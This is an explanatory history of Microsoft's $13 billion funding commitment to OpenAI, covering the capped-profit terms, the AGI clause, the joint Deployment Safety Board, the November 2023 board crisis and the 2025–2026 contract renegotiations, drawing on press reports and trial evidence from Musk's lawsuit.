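# Microsoft's $13 billion funding commitment to OpenAI, 2019–2026

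## The first $3 billion and its terms, 2019–2022

Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Quartz breaks the total into three tranches: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft provided the money in parts after committing it. In exchange it received a limited share of OpenAI's future profits, licences to OpenAI's models and the exclusive right to supply its computing. Most of those terms date from the first two tranches, which totalled $3 billion.

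Much of what the public knows about the first $3 billion and its terms comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024, and Microsoft became a co-defendant. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but by then the case had made many emails, contracts and depositions public. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, describes Musk's exhibits as a partial record, selected to support his claims.

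### A charity with a computing bill

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter later defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in the lawsuit published by FindLaw, recounts the founding promises that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to open-source it, and that nobody would run the organisation for private gain. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million.

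The work was expensive. Researchers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it on specialised processors, often thousands at a time. Few organisations own that much hardware, so most rent it from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its data centres. Microsoft's cloud service is Azure, and its main rival is Amazon Web Services. By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed AGI would take more capital than they could raise in donations. Musk, who had since left the board, put the need at "billions per year immediately or forget it" in a December 2018 email, one of the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

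In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which it described as "capped-profit" (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a set limit, and anything beyond the limit belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their money. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after producing $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples.

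The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company. Those who did could not vote on questions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. In a draft term sheet from August 2018, OpenAI advised investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could say what role money would play after AGI.

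According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI created the for-profit company because Microsoft and other backers wanted a financial return and would not give billions as charity. Investors' returns were capped, but an OpenAI representative testified that the cap for the partnership as a whole was "north of $250 billion". The court order states that returns had to reach that level before the nonprofit shared in what was left. The nonprofit kept control of the new company, into which OpenAI had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property.

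### Why Microsoft invested

Hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saw Amazon Web Services among the donors and asked colleagues whether anyone had invited Microsoft. Amazon was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 Altman instead negotiated $50 million of computing over three years from Microsoft, which he called a donation. In internal slides, Microsoft treated the deal as marketing, listing as benefits a "halo effect" for Azure's new processors and the chance to win over a prominent customer from Amazon.

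The following year OpenAI asked for far more, 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, an executive in Microsoft's cloud business, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google.

By January 2018 Microsoft's leaders were openly sceptical of OpenAI. In an email quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI’s founding* (2026), Nadella asked executives about the discount on Azure and wrote, "I can't tell what research they are doing". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the processors used for AI. Scott worried that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI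 might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way, and OpenAI was quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers. Even so, he was not sure that keeping its goodwill was worth the price.

Scott wrote the most quoted of these emails in March 2018, after Altman described plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers presented the email as proof that Microsoft understood what it was later paying for. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Scott gave a narrower account on the witness stand. He said he had questioned whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue such plans at all, and that the donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of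 Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, Scott learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was himself investing in the new company. That would have settled the worry about Hoffman, but not the broader question in the email, which was about more than one donor.

Microsoft changed its mind about funding OpenAI because of Google's lead in AI. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" when he saw how far ahead Google was in training models. That month Scott and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. In their memo, they described Microsoft as "scrambling to replicate" Google's results without enough people or experience to do it alone. They also argued that Azure lacked what Scott called a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands were extreme enough to show Microsoft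 what kind of data centre to build. Google had such a customer in its own researchers.

Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself. Nadella testified that he and Scott made the decision, because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models (systems that learn from text to produce text) was more promising than the alternatives. Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return. She remarked that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

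### The July 2019 contract

Microsoft put its $1 billion into OpenAI LP and received a convertible limited partnership interest, which carries a share of profits and can later be exchanged for another kind of stake. Microsoft's profits were capped at $20 billion, or 20 times its investment, according to the order on FindLaw. Four months earlier, OpenAI had announced a cap of 100 times for its first investors. Microsoft also obtained an option to invest a second billion.

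The split of the $1 billion between cash and credit for Azure services is not public. Neither company disclosed it when they announced the deal, and the court order does not include it. Nadella told the New York Times at the time that much of the money would eventually return to Microsoft, according to the news post *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*.

The money would return to Microsoft because of a second contract, the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, which bound both the OpenAI nonprofit and the company it controlled. Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and in exchange became the only cloud provider for both entities. This began Azure's exclusivity, which the companies loosened in 2025 and ended in April 2026. Microsoft (2019) also announced that OpenAI would move its existing services to Azure.

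Under the same contract, Microsoft became OpenAI's "preferred partner" for bringing its technology to market. It also received an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not release the model as open source. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2019) presented the arrangement as a way to protect its research. Brockman wrote that training AI is expensive and that building a product, the obvious way to pay for it, would have changed the laboratory's focus. Licensing to Microsoft let OpenAI leave product development to others.

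Investors had no vote on how OpenAI's management ran the company. But an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave them approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, mergers and dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the total, so in practice none could happen without its agreement. This rule did not let Microsoft direct OpenAI's research or choose its directors, but the power to block a change in the company's structure became important in 2025.

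### The AGI clause

OpenAI's announcement also gave the first public hint of an unusual term in the partnership, which set AGI apart from earlier technologies. Brockman wrote that OpenAI intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's release of the same day referred only to "new AI technologies", without that limit.

OpenAI later set out the rule more fully on its website, and the wording was in circulation by late 2023. The charter defined AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided whether OpenAI had built it. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the text: "The board determines when we've attained AGI". Once the board decided that a system was AGI, that system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Those terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology", as quoted in Fanatical Futurist (2023).

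Microsoft would therefore have lost the right to use or sell the AGI system but, on this wording, kept its licences to earlier models. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that the clause would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void", but the published sentence is narrower and does not mention Microsoft's share of profits as an investor. The contract may have been more precise, but the court order's summary of the 2019 agreement does not cover the clause.

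A charity had good reason to want this term. OpenAI's charter placed the mission of benefiting all of humanity above its financial goals, a point that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later used against the company. The profit cap could not protect that mission by itself, because it limited what Microsoft earned as an investor in OpenAI but not what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through its own products, which is where Hood expected the money to come from. If a licence to sell those models had covered a system able to do most paid work, one corporation could have collected much of the benefit that the nonprofit existed to distribute, and the cap would not have prevented it.

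The test, "most economically valuable work", was weak because it came with no list of jobs, no measurement and no threshold. Willison observes that a commercial agreement needs something more concrete. The nonprofit was also not a neutral judge, since it stood to regain the rights to its most valuable technology by declaring AGI. Microsoft had no obvious say, since the reported list of major decisions does not include such a declaration. In 2019, when most of Microsoft's executives saw AGI as a distant prospect, this probably looked like a minor concession. The companies revised the test more than once as the prospect came closer, and dropped the clause in April 2026.

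### GPT-3 and the second tranche

Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent prose from a short prompt. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. The 2019 contract allowed Microsoft to license a single model exclusively. The order does not name that model, but GPT-3 fits the description.

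The word "exclusive" was confusing here because other companies could use GPT-3 too. They did so through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's model and receive text back. OpenAI keeps the model and can change it, set its price or cut the customer off. But Microsoft had received "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", as Altman explained in a text message to Musk that October, and OpenAI remained free to offer access to everyone else. Altman defended the deal by saying that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars to compete with Google's laboratory DeepMind, and that Microsoft seemed to be the source that demanded the least compromise.

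Musk had already complained in public that the licence seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. At a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020, Nadella said the company needed to think through Musk's perspective. Notes from the meeting include the phrase "we are effectively owning" without an object; the judge presumed the missing word was OpenAI. The notes are too fragmentary to show whether the executives believed they owned OpenAI or feared that people would say so.

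By then the companies were discussing more money. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to "make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", so that Microsoft would be keen to invest again soon. Fundraising emails are often warm, and this one does not identify the terms OpenAI gave up. Still, its tone is very different from "in the spirit of a donation", the phrase OpenAI had used with investors two and a half years earlier.

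In a deal that closed in March 2021, Microsoft committed another $2 billion to OpenAI LP, with the right to redeem up to $12 billion. That cap was six times the investment, down from 20 times in 2019, in keeping with OpenAI's plan to offer lower multiples as it progressed. Together, the two tranches gave Microsoft a claim on up to $32 billion in exchange for $3 billion. The companies also amended their collaboration agreement so that Microsoft would build more supercomputing capacity and gain wider rights to commercialise the results. They announced none of this at the time. Microsoft disclosed the 2021 investment in January 2023, together with the $10 billion tranche.

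### Whether the money changed the charity

Critics objected before Microsoft had paid anything. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) asked what the sudden change of sector meant for the mission. The criticism grew sharper after Microsoft committed $1 billion that July. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the deal with OpenAI's founding opposition to giant corporations controlling powerful technology. Seven years later, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made the objection a legal argument, telling the jury that the turn to profit broke the charitable trust created by Musk's donations and that Microsoft's $13 billion had helped bring it about (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

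The dates are some evidence against the claim that Microsoft caused OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. OpenAI had drafted the for-profit term sheet by August 2018 and formed the company by March 2019, months before Microsoft signed. Microsoft's money made the for-profit company large, on terms that tied its research to Microsoft's data centres and its best model to Microsoft's products.

Nadella testified at trial that OpenAI had no better offer. According to California Insider, he said Microsoft "took the risks when no one else was willing" to back such a young laboratory. He said the arrangement, including the early discounts, had been commercial from the beginning.

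"No one else" is not literally true, because Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures had both invested in OpenAI LP before Microsoft did. It is more accurate as a description of large investments. If Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the partnership's capital, everyone else had contributed a little under $200 million, whereas Altman had told Scott in 2018 of plans to raise $500 million. Amazon is a possible exception, since Microsoft's executives had worried about losing OpenAI to it. But they feared losing a cloud customer, and none of the published emails shows Amazon offering a billion dollars.

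Nadella told the court that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world", which is true by the value of its holdings. But under cross-examination, GeekWire reported, he acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employee at the OpenAI nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source technology that it had produced.

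## The $10 billion investment and Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, 2022–2024

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to commit another $10 billion to OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM had licensed the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, then a small supplier, which could still sell it to IBM's competitors. Microsoft came to dominate the industry, and IBM eventually sold its PC business. In Nadella's comparison, Microsoft risked supplying the money and computers while OpenAI ended up with the more valuable business.

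Musk's lawyer produced the email at the 2026 trial. Nadella described the investment there as a "one-way door", a decision that is very hard to reverse. Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and outsourcing much of the core development, GeekWire reported. He therefore wanted Microsoft to have access to the intellectual property from the partnership and to keep building its own expertise.

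OpenAI had to show that it could sell its products. Mira Murati, then its vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She said in a deposition that Altman had told her reaching it was important to keep Microsoft's investments coming. According to GeekWire, Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott had set the target as the justification for the next round. That account of Microsoft's demand is second-hand, but OpenAI pursued the target by expanding its sales staff and its business with large companies.

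The two companies began negotiating in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Within two months the chatbot had 100 million users. In mid-January Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman asked whether Nadella preferred a particular date, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. OpenAI launched a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February.

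On 23 January 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI but did not name a sum, as DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) pointed out the same day. Microsoft promised more supercomputers and said it would put OpenAI's models into its consumer and business products. Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. Each company could sell the resulting technology independently, so they would compete for some of the same customers. OpenAI (2023) stressed that it was still a capped-profit company controlled by its nonprofit.

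### What $13 billion could return

That month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the cumulative $13 billion, or about 7.1 times the money. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target.

The $92 billion figure was probably the sum of Microsoft's profit caps. Subtracting the $32 billion limit on the first two tranches leaves $60 billion for the $10 billion tranche, or six times the investment, the same multiple as in 2021.

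A footnote in the memo added an annual increase of 20% from 2025. Compounded on the full $92 billion, the limit would have grown as follows:

| After the increase in | Microsoft's limit |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $110 billion |
| 2026 | $132 billion |
| 2027 | $159 billion |
| 2028 | $191 billion |

Press reports in January 2023 gave the order of payment. Microsoft would reportedly take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and then 49% until it reached the cap. On those percentages, OpenAI would have needed $17.3 billion in profit to repay the $13 billion. Paying the other $79 billion would have taken a further $161 billion in profit, for a total of nearly $179 billion. (This treats the $13 billion as part of the $92 billion and ignores anything OpenAI owed to other investors.)

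The footnote makes the cap look much weaker. A 20% increase on $92 billion is $18.4 billion. For Microsoft's 49% to cover that increase alone, OpenAI would have had to earn about $37.6 billion in a single year, and three years earlier it had been struggling to reach $100 million in revenue. If the increases had continued, the cap could have risen faster than Microsoft's payments added up. This would have hurt the OpenAI nonprofit, which was to receive the profits above the investors' caps. The companies removed the cap in October 2025.

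Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen deal documents, quoted its journalist Jeremy Kahn as saying that "OpenAI is lending the company to Microsoft" until it had repaid Microsoft. The quote fairly describes where the profits would go, but Fortune also wrote that OpenAI would effectively hand over control, even though a share of profits carries no votes and Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

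Nadella confirmed the memo's figures in his testimony and added that the return could just as easily have been zero. The $92 billion cap was the most Microsoft could earn, regardless of how likely that was, so it is poor evidence of what the company expected. It does show that Microsoft's board was considering a very large commercial return when the company invested.

### The Deployment Safety Board

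Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to decide whether new models were safe to release, which Microsoft (2023) described in a submission to the British government that October. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that met one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", such as its use in a product. Staff prepared a file for the reviewers on the risks they had found and how they had tested for them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the process in 2021 and had applied it to several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also carried out its own review after building a model into a product.

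In late 2022, Microsoft's test of a chatbot for its Bing search engine on members of the public in India raised doubts about whether the process worked. Semafor reported in February 2023 that one user had complained on a Microsoft forum about the chatbot calling her "irrelevant and doomed". Another wrote that Microsoft should either fix the bot completely or remove it. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know which product they meant.

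In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft tested this version without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. He said the board learned of the test through reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

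Microsoft's response changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that the Indian tests had used "earlier models", without saying whose. In June 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. The word "predecessor" is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to the British government that the board's processes dated from 2021, unless the companies were using the procedure before they formally created the board.

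Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, so his account alone would not settle the matter. But Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed insiders for a book on OpenAI, also concluded that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it. That winter, according to Hagey, Altman also told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. These accounts make it more likely than not that the Indian test used an OpenAI model and skipped the review.

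If so, the weakness was in the review's design. The review depended on the company that wanted to launch a product submitting it first, and the board was a joint body of the two companies, though the file could include third-party evaluations. The nonprofit's directors, whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit, relied on Altman to tell them what the reviewers had decided. OpenAI's own staff could raise objections but apparently could not enforce them. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, and Microsoft went ahead.

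### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 four of OpenAI's directors had lost confidence in Altman. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. They had also discovered that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. McCauley later testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

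On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

The directors did not consult Microsoft before removing Altman as chief executive. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and had committed $13 billion and rearranged its own research around the company. Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, had known since the night before. She called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

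On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Smith, whose lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", and were ready to register it on Monday morning. Microsoft would then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman answered "kk". Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, mostly to match employees' pay and the shares they had yet to receive.

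By Sunday the directors had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and his closest colleagues. He said in a deposition that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave for a competitor.

Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 then signed a letter saying they would resign unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an online history of the company. Nadella publicly offered to hire them all. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. Toner and McCauley left, and only Adam D'Angelo remained of the directors who had fired Altman. Meyer (2023) summed up the general verdict the next morning in a newsletter headlined *The OpenAI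 outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

### Why an investor without a vote mattered

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and Microsoft had no formal power to overrule them. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". As a limited partner, Microsoft could veto major decisions, but the reported list of those decisions does not include replacing the chief executive.

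OpenAI's employees would not accept the directors' decision, and Microsoft could offer them jobs. Employees who resign in protest usually give up their salary and unvested shares. Microsoft was prepared to replace both, which made a threat by nearly the whole staff to resign much more believable. Microsoft did not start the revolt, though, and few employees would have accepted its offer if they had been loyal to the directors. Over the weekend, Scott described a "whole horde" of employees who had already promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

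Microsoft's other contracts made the offer more credible. OpenAI trained its models on Azure and could not move to another cloud, so the staff could have resumed work on machines they already knew. Microsoft also held licences to OpenAI's models, and no other employer had anything comparable. The full licences are not public, and it is unclear whether they would have let a team inside Microsoft continue OpenAI's unfinished research. The directors would have been left with a charity that had few employees and depended on its main rival for computing.

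The influence of the undelivered money is harder to assess. Microsoft had delivered $11.9 billion of its $13 billion commitment by June 2026, so at least $1.1 billion, and probably much more, was still outstanding in November 2023. OpenAI was about to lose its staff and could hardly have been confident of collecting the rest. But GeekWire's accounts of the messages from that week do not mention any threat to withhold funds or computing. Carrying out such a threat would also have hurt Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's models into Bing and its other products. Because of the "massive dependency" Nadella described at trial, Microsoft could not easily let OpenAI fail, and it was willing to spend $25 billion to avoid losing the staff.

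### Choosing the directors

The clearest evidence of Microsoft's influence is a text thread from Tuesday 21 November in which Altman, who was negotiating his return, asked Nadella and Scott about possible directors. The court first released the thread with most names blacked out, but a version published during the trial revealed many of them.

Scott replied "strong no" and then "Strong strong no" to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He proposed Bing Gordon, a video game executive who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. At trial Nadella acknowledged objecting to both candidates because of their links to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI later appointed.

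Nadella's defence was that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. The thread partly supports him. Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman did not much like the arrangement either, but wrote that he wanted "to save this" and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection.

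But Altman's question also shows how he saw Microsoft's position. He was asking a company with no vote whether it could accept the people who would control a charity. GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". That goes a little too far, since Summers still joined the board and the thread doesn't show that Greene or Gordon would have become directors if Nadella had approved of them. Still, the nonprofit might well have benefited from a director who knew Google's or Amazon's cloud business, because its dependence on a single supplier was one of its biggest risks. Microsoft was that supplier, so it had an obvious interest in keeping such a person off the board.

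Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested as replacement directors had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, GeekWire reported. He called the old board's handling of the firing "amateur city" and said OpenAI needed directors mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". He also said that nobody had ever given him a specific reason for the firing beyond the public statement.

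### The observer seat

A week after Altman's return, Microsoft's formal role at OpenAI was still undecided. On 29 November, Meyer (2023) cited reports in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat on the enlarged board. OpenAI then announced that Microsoft would have an observer who could follow the board's discussions but not vote.

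Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft did not want a board seat, but Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reports that the company pushed for the observer role. These positions are compatible because a voting director of a charity has a legal duty to the charity's purposes, which would have put a Microsoft executive in an awkward position whenever those purposes conflicted with Microsoft's interests. An observer had no vote but would still hear about a plan to fire the chief executive more than 15 minutes in advance, unless the directors met without the observer.

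Microsoft held the seat for about eight months. It resigned with immediate effect in a letter to OpenAI on 9 July 2024, writing that it had seen "significant progress from the newly formed board" and no longer considered the role necessary. The letter did not mention competition law, but the November crisis had led regulators to examine whether the partnership amounted to a merger, and Axios noted that the resignation removed one possible objection. Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024) also linked the resignation to regulatory scrutiny in its headline.

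Apple was involved because OpenAI had reportedly planned to give a similar observer seat to Phil Schiller, an Apple executive, after agreeing to connect ChatGPT to the iPhone's voice assistant. OpenAI decided to have no board observers and promised to brief its main partners and investors in other ways. Microsoft could no longer observe board meetings, but it kept its consent rights as a limited partner, its licences and its exclusive cloud contract.

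## How the contract was renegotiated, 2024–2026

In 2024 OpenAI began planning to turn its capped-profit company into an ordinary one. Microsoft could veto a change in the company's structure. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI dropped that part after the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected. It still needed a structure that investors would fund. The Japanese group SoftBank had promised $40 billion, half of it only if OpenAI restructured and lifted the cap on returns.

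OpenAI also wanted more computing power. The original contract made Azure its only cloud provider, and Windows Central reported that Altman had complained about Microsoft's ability to meet OpenAI's needs. Microsoft wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's models, which it had built into its Copilot assistant and other products. The contract ran only to 2030, and the AGI clause could cut off Microsoft's access to the most valuable models sooner.

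The companies also paid each other a revenue share, a percentage of sales owed even when the payer is losing money. This was separate from Microsoft's capped claim on OpenAI's profits as an investor. According to a report carried by Ammon News, OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure.

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the companies rewrote their agreement three times:

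| | Azure exclusivity | AGI clause | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Azure is OpenAI's only cloud | OpenAI's board declares AGI; Microsoft gets no rights to AGI systems | Each company pays the other |
| January 2025 | Microsoft gets the first chance to supply new computing; the API stays on Azure | No announced change | No change |
| October 2025 | OpenAI can buy computing anywhere; the API stays on Azure until AGI | Outside experts must verify a declaration; Microsoft keeps model rights to 2032 regardless | OpenAI pays until the experts verify AGI |
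| April 2026 | OpenAI can sell on any cloud; products ship first on Azure | Announcement does not mention AGI | Microsoft stops paying; OpenAI pays to 2030, up to a cap |

### A right of first refusal

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it would replace its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first and could go to a rival only if Microsoft could not or would not supply the capacity. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI announce key change to their multi-year partnership* linked the change to Stargate, OpenAI's project to build large data centres with other partners. Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI building its own capacity, mainly for research and training.

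The new right covered only the supply of computing. Microsoft kept its exclusivity over OpenAI's API. OpenAI also committed to large new purchases of Azure services.

Microsoft probably gave up less than it seemed to. A company that builds data centres for one customer takes a large risk on that customer's future, and the right of first refusal let Microsoft choose which projects to take on. Its capital expenditure still exceeded $145 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

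OpenAI soon used its new freedom to sign a multibillion-dollar cloud deal with Oracle and, in the summer of 2025, another with Google, according to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026).

### The dispute over AGI

The published AGI clause contained no measurable test, but the companies had reportedly agreed on one privately in 2023. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the private agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to the documents.

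The reported test measured profits, whereas the charter's definition compares machines with human workers. Microsoft's own profit caps came to $92 billion, which would account for most of the test's $100 billion threshold. The cap for the whole partnership was above $250 billion, so the $100 billion may have covered only some investors. If the threshold was based largely on Microsoft's caps, Microsoft would keep its rights roughly until OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft everything it was owed.

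The test was still open to dispute. It required only that OpenAI have systems with "the ability to generate" the money, so a forecast might have been enough to meet it before OpenAI had earned the money.

The contract is not public, and accounts also differ on whether the profit test limited the board's discretion. According to The Information, the test was the only way to establish AGI under the contract. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes two triggers: a declaration by the board, which alone could make one, or a set level of profitability. If TechRepublic is right, the board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by a vote. Under The Information's version, it would have needed financial projections, which Microsoft could have disputed.

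TechRepublic reports that the contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Microsoft could therefore lose access to OpenAI's best technology without having been free to build a replacement from what it had learned. The AGI clause gave OpenAI strong leverage, but Microsoft had leverage too because it could block the restructuring.

The negotiations continued through much of 2025. According to TechRepublic, there were weeks of speculation that the partnership was deteriorating, but neither company said much in public and Nadella played down the stakes. In September the companies announced a preliminary deal. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that relations had become strained, and that Microsoft now considered OpenAI a competitor and was relying more on its own models.

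### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh its stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

Ordinary shares replaced the capped claims on profit, so Microsoft's return no longer had an upper limit. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, on an as-converted basis, which counts every convertible holding as shares. The stake had been 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds. At that valuation, the whole company was worth $500 billion, and Microsoft's stake was worth more than ten times its $13 billion commitment.

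The companies also rewrote the AGI clause. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments, Microsoft's exclusive licence and its exclusivity over the API. The companies also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

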